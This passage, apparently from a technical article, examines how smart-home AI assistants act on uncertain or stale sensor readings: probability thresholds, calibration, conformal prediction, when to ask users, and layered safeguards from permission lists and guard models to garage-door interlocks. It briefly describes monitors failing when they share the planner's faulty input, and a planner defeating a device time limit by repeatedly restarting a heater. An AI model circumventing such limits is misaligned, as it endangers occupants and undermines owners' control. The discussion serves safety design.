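The assistant should not act. In fact it should not act even on a brand-new reading, since 2% is already slightly above the threshold.

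These figures assume that, before the reading, the house was as likely to be empty as occupied. At 3 a.m., it might be occupied on 95 nights out of 100. A fresh "empty" reading from the same sensor would then be wrong 28% of the time, because the house is so rarely empty at that hour that false readings make up a larger share of all "empty" readings.

### What a second sensor adds

If a second sensor with the same error rate also reports an empty house, and the two sensors' errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04% of the cases where they agree. Once the readings are two minutes old, *p* rises to about 1.7%, which is still low enough for the assistant to act.

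But the two readings may reach the assistant through the same hub. If there is a 1% chance that the hub has frozen and is repeating old values unrelated to the current state of the house, *p* rises to 2.2%, because the readings would agree just as well with a frozen hub as with a working one.

| Evidence that the house is empty | Chance that it is wrong | Turn off the heating? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, 2 minutes ago | 1.6% | Yes |
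| Perfect sensor, 40 minutes ago | 24% | No |
| Sensor with 2% errors, 2 minutes ago | 3.6% | No |
| Two such sensors, independent | 1.7% | Yes |
| Two such sensors, 1% chance of a frozen hub | 2.2% | No |

A third sensor on the same hub would leave the last figure at 2.2%, because nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the hub and the two minutes. A phone's location would help more if it reached the assistant without going through the hub. Two motion sensors can also fail together even when the hub is working, since both will miss a person who is lying still.

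### When to measure again

A third option is to get better evidence first. A check that settled the question would let the assistant avoid both mistakes, so it is worth whatever the better of the two blind choices would have cost:

value of a perfect check = the smaller of *pH* and (1 − *p*)*W*

With the 40-minute-old reading, the expected loss is 24 from acting without checking again and 1.5 from waiting, so a check is worth up to 1.5. The assistant should poll the sensor, because the loss from polling is far smaller than that. A check is worth most, 1.96, at the threshold where acting and waiting are equally good, and its value falls towards zero as the assistant's estimate approaches certainty either way.

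Taking a new reading from the same sensor can replace an outdated value, but it doesn't correct a recurring fault. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, borrow the term "epistemic action" from cognitive science for anything an agent does to improve its evidence before a decision. They distinguish between acquiring missing evidence, transforming existing evidence, and probing a system so that its response reveals something about it.

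All three could help with a nursery thermometer that may be stuck on 16 degrees. The assistant could acquire a reading from another thermometer. It could transform the existing data by plotting the last nine hours, which would show a suspiciously flat line. Or it could probe by running the heater briefly to see whether the reading moves. Only the probe could do harm, and a short one might prove nothing because rooms warm slowly.

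Measuring constantly is rarely practical on a wearable. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for smart glasses that offers help without being asked, and they found that running the camera at a high rate all day used too much power. Their system leaves low-power sensors on and takes a picture every 60 seconds. When the wearer starts moving or comes near a place such as a shop or a bus stop, it takes one every 5 seconds. A vision-language model then judges whether the wearer is likely to need help. If so, the system keeps the higher rate, and if not, it returns to the lower one.

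Walking raises *r* in the formula, so the system uses more recent evidence. A home assistant could do the same by polling its occupancy sensors more often after the front door opens. Yang and colleagues tested whether the glasses offered help at useful moments, such as when the wearer was shopping, but did not test safety or broken sensors. A failed motion sensor would presumably leave the camera at its slow rate even when the surroundings were changing.

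### Can the model supply the probability?

Every calculation so far needs *p*. For a simple sensor, an engineer can estimate it from test results and the hub's history. For a judgement that combines a dozen readings, the obvious shortcut is to prompt the language model for an estimate.

That works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements it makes with 90% confidence are true. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how tools affect calibration by giving a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, factual questions with and without a search tool, and mathematics problems with and without a tool for running code. The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong in all three arrangements, so lower is better.

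| Questions | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (NQ), with search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Factual (HotpotQA), with search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024), with code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), with code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

With search, the model got more answers right but was also more confident in its wrong ones. Running code made it less confident, perhaps because a failed program signals that the answer may be wrong. Xuan and colleagues group API queries with search, as tools that bring in outside information of uncertain quality. By that reasoning, a thermometer reading would make a model more confident but no better at detecting a faulty thermometer. They did not test sensors, and their 3-billion-parameter model is far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

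The heating decision depends on whether confidence is 98% or 99%. A model with 95% confidence in its wrong answers can't estimate confidence that precisely.

Training can improve matters. Xuan and colleagues rewarded models for both correct answers and honest confidence. If *c* is the confidence the model states, between 0 and 1, one version of their reward is

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *c*)²) for a correct answer, and −β₂*c*² for a wrong one

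where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence loses nine times as much as one stated with 30%. Even the least confident correct answer earns more than any wrong one, so the model can't do well by giving poor answers and admitting to them. The training cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by up to 68% in models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. To repeat this for a home, a developer would need thousands of readings with a record of which ones were wrong, and few homes keep such a record.

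Whether an assistant asks for clarification also depends on which kind of uncertainty it is told to rate. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model in a simulated household to rate the uncertainty of the request from 0 (the goal specifies everything) to 1 (critical details are missing). The model must ask for clarification if the rating reaches a set level. "Turn off the heating if the house is empty" would rate close to 0 because the request is clear, even if the assistant is unsure whether the house is empty.

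### Asking for help with a statistical guarantee

KnowNo, a method for robots, uses conformal prediction to get useful guarantees from a model whose confidence is unreliable. This statistical technique turns the model's raw scores into a set of options likely to include the right one. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

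1. People collect a calibration set, which in the experiments had 400 example situations, and label the right action in each.
2. For every situation, the language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.
3. The software records how badly the model did on each example, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right action.
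4. It sorts these scores and picks a cut-off that depends on the failure rate ε that the user will accept. With 400 examples and ε = 15%, the basic formula picks the 341st score from the bottom. If that score were 0.93, the rule would be to keep every option with a probability of at least 7%.
5. In a new situation, the robot applies the rule. If one option remains, it acts. If several remain, it shows them to a person and asks.

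If the model gave the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 30%, both would stay in the set and the robot would ask. If it gave them 96% and 2%, the robot would go ahead with the plastic one.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right action at least 85% of the time, provided that new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter so that this guarantee holds for 99% of possible calibration sets. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plan will also be right at least 85% of the time.

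This method works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model gives the right action a low probability more often, so the method sets a lower threshold for keeping an option. More options then remain, and the robot asks more questions. In a real office kitchen, a robot using Google's PaLM 2 asked for help in 67% of trials and chose the right plan in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. With GPT-3.5, tested without the robot, the plans were just as good, but the system needed help in 86% of cases.

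The robot completed 76% of the kitchen tasks, below the target of 85%. This shortfall is consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. An assistant that correctly decides to lock the door will also fail if the bolt jams.

### Why the guarantee lapses when a sensor fails

Ren and colleagues say their main limitation is that the guarantee assumes the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly. They left perception errors to future work.

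Suppose a developer calibrates a heating assistant on 400 situations in which every thermometer works. In those situations, when the nursery thermometer reads 16 degrees, turning on the heater is nearly always right. Later, the thermometer sticks at 16 while the room is at 27. The model receives the same text as it would from a working thermometer, so one option remains and the assistant turns on the heater without asking. This situation comes from a different distribution than the calibration set, so the 85% no longer applies, and nothing in the output shows this.

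Adding examples with faulty sensors to the calibration set restores the guarantee but may not make the assistant safer, because conformal prediction can't separate two situations that look identical to the model. For example, if 5% of the examples contain a fault that reverses the right action and leaves no trace in the text, a method with ε = 15% can count all of them among its permitted failures, and the assistant can keep heating rooms that are already hot. With ε = 2%, the method has to keep options to which the model gives almost no probability, so the assistant will ask about nearly everything.

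The guarantee is also an average over all situations. A method that fails 2% of the time could fail only in the rare situations where a mistake hurts somebody. The guarantee counts putting the wrong plastic bowl in the microwave and putting in a metal one as equally bad errors, whereas the threshold *W* / (*W* + *H*) is different for each action.

### Planners that list what they are assuming

Some newer systems make the planner's assumptions explicit. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's reasoning contains many guesses about things the model has not seen, such as whether there is food in a cupboard, and that the model rarely weighs these guesses against one another.

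Their system, PCE, has three stages. A planner proposes an action and writes out its reasoning. A second call to the model picks out the uncertain assumptions and arranges them in a tree up to three levels deep, where each branch treats an assumption as true or false and ends in an action. One branch might end in searching the kitchen and another in asking a partner what they have found. A third call then scores each branch:

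score = likelihood × gain − cost

The likelihood is the chance that the branch's assumptions are true, the gain is how much the action would then advance the goal, and the cost depends on the distance to walk or the length of the message. Looking and asking are compared on the same scale.

Seo, Lim and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents that fetched objects in simulated homes. With GPT-4o mini, PCE took an average of 43 steps and sent 1.7 messages, compared with 47 to 64 steps and 6 to 10 messages for four other systems. PCE also did best with two open models, but the test set had only ten tasks.

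The formula omits something important for safety. If a branch's assumptions are false, it counts the gain as zero but subtracts no penalty. That is reasonable when a wrong guess means walking to an empty cupboard. Applied to the heating with the 40-minute-old reading, the formula would multiply the fuel saving by 76%, subtract a negligible cost and turn the heating off. To make the score consistent with the rule for acting, a developer would have to subtract the expected harm, (1 − likelihood) × *H*.

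The likelihoods are rough, too. Four experts rated the same scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5, and the model's likelihood ratings differed from theirs by 0.91 on average. *From Assumptions to Actions* calls this strong agreement, but if the experts' ratings were spread evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Scores like these can help decide which room to search first, but they can't show whether *p* is 1% or 4%.

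Listing the assumptions may be the more useful half of the method. Other experts judged 81% of the assumptions valid, and 77% even when the planner's reasoning was vague. If a planner wrote "this assumes that the occupancy reading is current", ordinary code could check the reading's age.

### Looking before asking

A smart-home agent can often work out what the user means by checking the state of the home. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bedroom with two lamps. If the user says "Turn on the lamp" and one is already on, the agent should turn on the other without asking. If both are off, it should ask which one to turn on.

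DS-IA first has a language model compare the request with a snapshot of every device. A second model call writes the commands, and fixed code then checks that each room exists, that the device is in it and that the device can carry out the command. On a benchmark of 50 tasks, using GPT-4o-mini, DS-IA completed 71% of the clear tasks without a needless question, compared with 43% for an earlier agent called SAGE. DS-IA asked fewer needless questions but, like SAGE, still asked when it should have in 75% of the ambiguous tasks. With so few tasks, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

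A separate test with a smaller model covered requests for devices that did not exist. When a user asked to adjust the dehumidifiers in a store room that the home did not have, SAGE adjusted the dehumidifier in the study instead. DS-IA correctly rejected 87% of such single commands, compared with 14% for an ordinary prompt. In a further test, removing the first stage lowered the rejection rate only from 89% to 83%, which suggests that the fixed checks accounted for most of the rejections. However, this caution lowered accuracy on valid single commands from 67% with the ordinary prompt to 50%.

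DS-IA relies entirely on its snapshot, and Jin and colleagues list its need for a fresh snapshot as the main limitation. If somebody has switched off the first lamp at the wall and the hub still shows it as on, the agent will turn on the second without asking. That mistake hardly matters with lamps, but with two heaters the agent could heat the wrong bedroom. Asking the user, which the agent has learned not to do in such cases, might have revealed the error.

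Benchmarks can discourage agents from asking users to confirm sensor readings. *SMH-Bench* uses a language model to judge whether an agent's question was necessary, and instructs it to fail any question that repeats information already in the summary of the home. This rule is sensible in a simulator, where the summary is always right. But a sensor in a real house can be wrong, so "The sensor shows nobody at home. Is that right?" may be the best question to ask, and an agent tuned to score well on the benchmark would learn to avoid it.

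### What a question costs

Questions take up people's time. Seo, Lim and colleagues had twelve people work with the PCE agent in a simulated home. The pairs averaged 72 steps when the agent chose when to speak, 76 when it could not speak and 114 when it had to send a message before every physical action. Participants complained that the agent kept interrupting them when it had to send these messages. They also found the silent agent hard to trust, even though it was nearly as fast as the one that chose when to speak.

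*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when an answer should reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. But a question that removes a lot of uncertainty may still not be worth asking if every answer leads to the same action or if a mistake would hardly matter.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take the stakes into account. Their method has the language model list the possible truths with a probability for each, imagine the likely answers to a question and revise the probabilities after each answer. It then calculates

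value of the question = expected result after the answer − expected result now

and asks only if this exceeds the cost of the question. The value of a perfect check on the heating is a special case, in which the answer removes all doubt.

The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. A correct diagnosis scored ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal, so the method kept asking questions for longer in the medical task. It matched or beat the best competing method in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the competing methods had settings tuned for each task. The table shows Gemini's average score on the combined animal and medical games.

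| Cost of each question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty per question was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing and score zero, but the method kept asking questions that were not worth the penalty. This is probably because it relies on the model's own probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be reasonably calibrated for animals and less so for diseases. The experiments also assume that every question carries the same penalty. In a home, the fifth question of the evening probably annoys people more than the first, and a question at three in the morning is more disruptive than either.

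### When the answer is incomplete, or nobody answers

A person's reply, like a sensor reading, can be wrong or incomplete. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, measured this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or staff. In each task, a person knows a few facts that are missing from the records, for example that one vehicle has to be back by 10:00. Some of these facts change the best plan, while others sound just as important but don't affect it. The person answers only specific questions, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

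To decide which facts matter, the team calculates a fact's regret:

regret = the smallest, over all plans, of the plan's worse loss with and without the fact

If the same plan is best whether or not a fact is true, the regret is zero and the assistant has no reason to ask about it. In the heating example, not knowing whether a grandmother is asleep upstairs has a regret of 2, because the safest plan is to leave the heating on, which wastes fuel worth 2 if she is not there. Not knowing whether she is asleep or reading has a regret of zero, because leaving the heating on is best either way.

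Four leading models could mostly plan well enough, but they were poor at telling which facts to ask about. They uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of similar-looking facts that did not. When the request left out the facts that mattered, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

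In 79 sessions with 19 participants, after the agent had proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% when an ordinary language model played the user. Tests that use simulated users may therefore make asking look more effective than it is. The sessions involved work schedules, not homes, but a parent who is asked whether everyone has left could easily answer "Yes, we're on the motorway" and forget that a grandmother is staying. "Is anyone still in the house?" would be a better question, and "Is your mother still upstairs?" would be better still if the assistant knows about the visit.

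Sometimes nobody answers the assistant's question. If the chance of getting an answer in time is *a*, a question that would otherwise be worth *V* is worth only *aV*, while the burden of asking stays the same. The assistant also needs to know how long to wait and what to do if no answer comes. KnowNo doesn't address this because it assumes that a person is always there to choose an option or stop the robot.

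Once the time is up, the assistant should still apply the rule for acting, using whatever evidence it has. This will usually favour leaving the heating as it is, since another hour of fuel costs little. With a gas reading, waiting for a reply is dangerous, so the assistant should sound the alarm before asking.

An assistant should be careful about treating a lack of response as evidence that a house is empty. Someone who has fallen and can't get up may not trigger the motion sensors or answer the speaker. The assistant could then wrongly conclude that nobody is home and turn off the heating when doing so would cause the most harm.

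## Which safeguards still hold when the model is wrong?

An assistant that wrongly decides a house is empty will do less harm if the boiler has a minimum temperature that the assistant cannot change. A person who had fallen upstairs would be uncomfortable at 16 degrees but much safer than in an unheated house. The minimum still holds because it doesn't depend on the planner, the hub or the motion sensors. Many other safeguards depend on at least one of them.

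| Safeguard | What it relies on | If the planner reasons badly | If the hub's readings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The planner following it | May fail | Usually fails |
| List of permitted commands | Ordinary code | Blocks forbidden commands only | Blocks forbidden commands only |
| Permission with a condition, such as "only if somebody is home" | Ordinary code and a reading | Works | Fails if that reading is wrong |
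| Second model that judges each action | Another model, usually with the same input | Often helps | Usually fails |
| Limit or sensor inside the device | The device's own parts | Works | Works |
| Stand-alone smoke alarm | Its own detector, battery and siren | Works | Works |

The last two rows look best, but each of those safeguards covers only one danger. A smoke alarm does nothing about an unlocked door.

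### Lists of permitted commands

According to Home Assistant, the connection that outside apps use to operate a home makes all its tools available by default, although the owner can change this. *Mesa-core*, a post on the project's forum, presents a software library that developers can build into such a connection to restrict it. The library gives each device one of four modes: the assistant may act freely, must ask first, may only read the device's state, or may not use the device at all. By default, the assistant can switch lights freely, can't use locks or alarm panels, and has to ask about everything else. The owner can change these settings. When several rules apply, the library follows the strictest one, and it blocks anything it can't verify.

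In a test that the post cites, a connection with mesa-core blocked every action on off-limits devices, while connections without it blocked 10% to 16% of them. The figures come from the developer's own site, but they are plausible because looking up a device in a list takes no judgement. They cover only off-limits devices. A nursery heater would fall under "ask first", and a parent who has just asked for a warmer room will probably approve it. That approval would not reveal that the thermometer had been stuck on 16 degrees since noon.

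If a permission rule depends on a sensor reading, a faulty sensor can make the rule allow the wrong action. *Childproofing the Control Plane*, a blog post from February 2026, proposes checking an assistant's commands with Cedar, a language for writing access rules. One sample rule forbids unlocking doors under any circumstances, so no sensor error can affect it. Another lets the assistant set the bedroom temperature in the evening if somebody is home. If the home's presence sensor is stuck on "home", the false reading can both prompt the planner to heat the bedroom and make the rule allow it. The post describes a bedroom sensor that counts a dog as a person. It presents a design that had not yet been connected to a home, so there are no test results.

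*An AI-Driven Multimodal Smart Home Platform for Continuous Monitoring and Assistance* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a list of safe commands in a system for people recovering from a stroke. Its assistant, Auto-Care, uses GPT-4o mini, which receives minute-by-minute data on heart rate, skin temperature, light and whether the patient is walking, sitting or falling. It can adjust lights and air conditioning, give advice or alert a caregiver. In one example, when a patient's heart rate and temperature rose during walking practice, Auto-Care paused the session, recommended a drink and turned on the air conditioning.

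Before a command reaches a device, fixed rules reject it if it is incomplete or outside the system's scope. A second check compares it with the list of safe actions. In a test with 100 prompts, these checks caught all 7 faulty outputs and apparently blocked no good ones. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and a filter that missed a third of faulty outputs would still catch all 7 about 6% of the time.

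The paper reports no test with false sensor readings, and the filter would probably miss their effects. For example, a badly fitted wristband could report a rising skin temperature on a cold day, prompting the assistant to turn on the air conditioning. The filter would let the command through because it is on its list of allowed commands, and a patient with severe weakness may not be able to get up and turn the air conditioning off.

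The filter also can't detect when the model should have sent a command but didn't. If the camera software mistakes a fall for sitting, Auto-Care may send no command, so the filter has nothing to check. The software classified activities with 99.3% accuracy. At one classification a minute, that would mean about ten mistakes a day, though most would probably be mix-ups between harmless activities.

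### A second model as judge

A model that judges each action can, in principle, recognise that a permitted command is dangerous in a particular room. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents such a guard for household robots. The guard receives a picture and a proposed action, decides whether the action is risky, and identifies the type of risk and the hazard. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the power strip away is not.

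The team trained two small models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, on 15,100 pairs of computer-generated images and actions. Some pairs show a hazard that the action avoids, and others show the same action after the hazard has gone, so a model can't succeed just by spotting an object such as a power strip. The main test used 329 real photographs, taken mostly in and around the researchers' homes, and a second test used generated images not used in training.

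| Model | Risk judged correctly, real photos | Risk judged correctly, generated images | Hazard identified in detected risks, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, without the training | 47.3 | 58.3 | 10.5 |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | 51.6 | 68.3 | 7.4 |
| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | 54.3 | 71.2 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8 | 69.1 | 33.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4 | 61.4 | 29.3 |

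The training clearly helped the 4-billion-parameter model, and the result supports the team's claim that a small guard can compete with much larger models. But about half the photographs show risky cases, so guessing would score about 50%, and no model did much better. On a smaller sample of the same photographs, people scored 85.6%, while both versions of EMBGuard scored 50.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 83.3% of the safe cases. If exactly half of the cases were risky, its overall score implies that it flagged nearly all the risky ones, which is only about 1.2 times the rate for safe ones, so a warning was weak evidence that an action was dangerous. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, Gemini caught 88.2% of the risky steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may be better, and Choi and colleagues report that EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms than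 the large models, though they did not test it on a physical robot.

A warning with the wrong explanation can also mislead the planner. In a test, three planners received the guards' outputs at steps where a risk arose. Their next actions matched those in human-written plans in 90.4% of cases when the guard identified both the type of risk and the hazard correctly, 58.6% when it got only the hazard wrong, and 28.4% when it got both wrong. A smart-home guard that correctly objected to an action but blamed the wrong device could therefore prompt a useless or harmful correction.

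### When the planner and the guard share a fault

These errors occurred with clear pictures. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guard assumes the picture shows every hazard, and give the example of a lit stove outside the camera's view. If the planner uses the same camera, it will miss the stove too. The nursery thermometer causes the same problem with text input. A guard that reads "16 degrees" will approve the heater for the same reason the planner chose it, even if a different company trained the guard.

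A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *e* be the share of requests for which the planner chooses a harmful action, and *m* the share of harmful actions that the guard misses when its own input is correct. Let *s* be the share of harmful choices that result from a false reading which the guard also receives and can't detect. Then

harmful actions that get through = *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*)

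The table uses invented figures and assumes 50 harmful choices in 1,000 requests.

| Harmful choices caused by a shared false reading | Guard's miss rate on the others | Harmful actions that get through, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5 |
| 40% | 10% | 23 |
| 40% | 1% | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 14 |

Making the guard ten times better prevents 3 more harmful actions, while halving the number of shared false readings prevents 9. A developer would therefore often gain more from giving the guard a second thermometer than from buying a better model. The monitor that Kaynar and colleagues tested was limited in the same way, because it repeated the agent's sums on the same incomplete rows.

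A guard that receives the same input as the planner can still be useful when the planner has misinterpreted a correct sensor reading or chosen the wrong device, because the evidence of the mistake is in the text or the picture.

### Safeguards inside the device

An interlock is a hardware or fixed-software rule that blocks a dangerous action whatever command the planner sends. Garage doors are a good example, because a heavy door can crush a child and US law sets out in detail how the opener must prevent this. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) first issued the standard in 1991. According to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2016) and its later amendment, the usual kind of door, which closes downwards, has several layers of protection:

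- The opener must start to reverse the door within two seconds of contact with an obstruction. This has to work even if external sensors or their low-voltage wiring have failed.
- Most openers also use an electric eye, a beam of light across the doorway. If something interrupts the beam, a closing door reverses and an open door stays open. A pressure-sensitive strip on the door's edge can do the same job.
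- If the door has not closed fully within 30 seconds, the opener raises it again.
- A red handle lets a person detach the door from the opener by hand.

The layers rely on different evidence: contact, light, elapsed time and a person's judgement. A dirty lens can disable the electric eye without affecting the other three layers.

The standard also requires the opener to check, at least once during each closing cycle, that the external sensor is present and working. If the sensor is missing or has failed, or the opener has lost its wireless signal, a closing door must open and an open door must stay within a foot of its highest position. The same applies when a wireless sensor's battery is flat.

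Test engineers also try to fool the electric eye by shining a 500-watt lamp at it, since bright light could hide an interrupted beam. If they calculate a failure rate for the whole protection system, it must not exceed six failures per million hours, or about one in 19 years of continuous operation. A recent copy of the rule on Lexaris, a site that monitors legislation, also calls for a failure-mode and effect analysis, in which engineers work out what happens when each part fails. Such an analysis is practical for an opener or a fixed smoke rule, but not for a language model.

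CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) added rules for accessories that close the door over the internet. These rules would apply to a language-model assistant that works through such an accessory:

- The accessory must not override or change the door's own protection. One that sends only a brief signal to start the door meets this requirement.
- A siren or similar device must sound and a light must flash for at least five seconds before the door closes. Anyone who presses an ordinary door control during this warning cancels the movement.
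- If the door's protection reverses it, the accessory may try once more. After two attempts, remote closing stops working until somebody uses an ordinary control, such as the wall button.

The last rule is very useful when a planner retries failed commands. The planner might treat a reversal as a temporary error and send "close" twenty times, but the door would try to close on a child at most twice. DASMA (2020), the trade association for door makers, warns that not all third-party devices and apps are certified, so owners need to check before connecting one.

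The interlock protects people from a closing garage door, but it doesn't stop an assistant from opening the garage to a thief. A permitted-command list can block that action, so a home needs both.

Electric heaters commonly have a thermal cut-out, a switch that breaks the circuit when the heater itself gets too hot, for example because a blanket covers it. The cut-out prevents a fire even if the planner leaves the heater on. It does not protect a baby from a hot room, because a nursery at 30°C is still far too cool to trip the switch.

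The heater's own room thermostat, if it has one, is a better safeguard. A parent can set the dial to about 20 degrees and let the assistant control only the plug. If the thermometer on the windowsill sticks at 16, the room won't overheat, because the thermostat uses a separate sensor to turn the heater off.

Stand-alone smoke and carbon monoxide alarms also work independently of the assistant, so they can still warn people of hazards it misses or explains away. The alarm should sound as soon as its own detector triggers, before any model interprets the reading. The assistant can also message someone who is out, but it should have no command that silences the alarm. If the assistant wrongly blamed smoke on frying fish, it might not send that message, but the alarm would keep sounding.

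### What a device should do when it loses contact

Loss of contact makes a safe response harder to define. Under the garage-door standard, if the external sensor fails, a door that closes downwards must open, but a door that slides sideways must not move in either direction. The standard doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that a sliding door can trap somebody at either end of its travel.

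Other devices in the home need different fail-safe states too. The following choices seem reasonable for an ordinary household.

| Device | State after losing contact | Main reason | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric hob | Off | An unattended pan can catch fire | A spoiled meal |
| Heating for a frail person in winter | On, at a moderate temperature | A cold room can cause serious harm | Wasted fuel |
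| Plug-in heater in a nursery | Off, if the house has other heating | The room may overheat | The room may cool |
| Extractor fan needed by a gas appliance | On | Fumes may build up | Noise and heat loss |
| Front-door lock | Locked from outside, but easy to open by hand from inside | Burglary and fire | A rescuer needs a key or another way in |

The right choice also depends on how long the fault may go unnoticed. A hob can safely stay off for a week, but a frail person could be harmed if their heating were off that long.

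Unlocking the door whenever the hub fails would help people escape a fire, but it would also let a burglar in during an internet outage. Keeping it locked in both directions could trap the family. A handle that always opens the door from inside avoids both problems, because the door can stay locked from outside and escape no longer depends on the hub, the battery or the planner. This may not suit a household where somebody with dementia tends to leave at night, so a caregiver may also need an alert when the door opens.

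The fail-safe state has to be stored in the device, because the hub can't send a command when the connection is down. A heater could restart a timer whenever it receives a message from the hub, and switch to its fail-safe state if the timer runs out. That would detect a dead hub, but a hub working from yesterday's temperatures would keep restarting the timer.

A maximum running time protects against more faults. If a nursery heater always switches off after an hour, a stuck thermometer, a bad plan or a lost connection can do less harm. A planner could defeat the limit by turning the heater on again every hour, so the device should require a person to press a button after the second restart, a rule adapted from the garage-door standard.

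The wireless rule for garage doors covers the link between the opener and its sensor, a link that matters much more for safety than the internet connection. If the internet fails just after an assistant starts the door moving, the opener can still detect an obstruction because this protection does not depend on the assistant. Eight Sleep's beds lacked such independence during the 2025 AWS outage.

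### What safeguards cost

Every safeguard sometimes blocks something useful. Mesa-core's default settings block all use of locks, so the assistant can't lock the back door at bedtime. A finer rule could allow locking but forbid unlocking, which would restore most of the convenience. But someone might be in the garden without a key, so perhaps the assistant should ask before locking the door. If it asks about every device, though, people will start approving requests without reading them.

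Safeguards inside devices can also trip when nothing is wrong. Cooking can set off a smoke alarm, and a spider's web can interrupt the electric eye on a garage door opener. False trips give owners a reason to take out the battery or defeat the sensor. If an owner fixed the two halves of the electric eye face to face on a shelf, the opener would still pass its self-test, because the beam would be working and unbroken. The door would still have its two-second reversal, but that starts only after the door has touched somebody.

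A guard model that raises many false alarms is even easier to disable, since the owner may only have to change a setting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-alarm rate in the photograph test, it would wrongly flag five out of six safe actions, and few families would keep it on.

A safeguard is more likely to stay in use if it offers a safe way to continue after a false trip. When the electric eye on a garage door fails, CPSC allows the opener to switch to a mode in which a person closes the door by holding down a button within sight of it. If they let go before the door has closed, it goes back up. The owner can still close the garage, and a person watches the doorway in place of the failed sensor.
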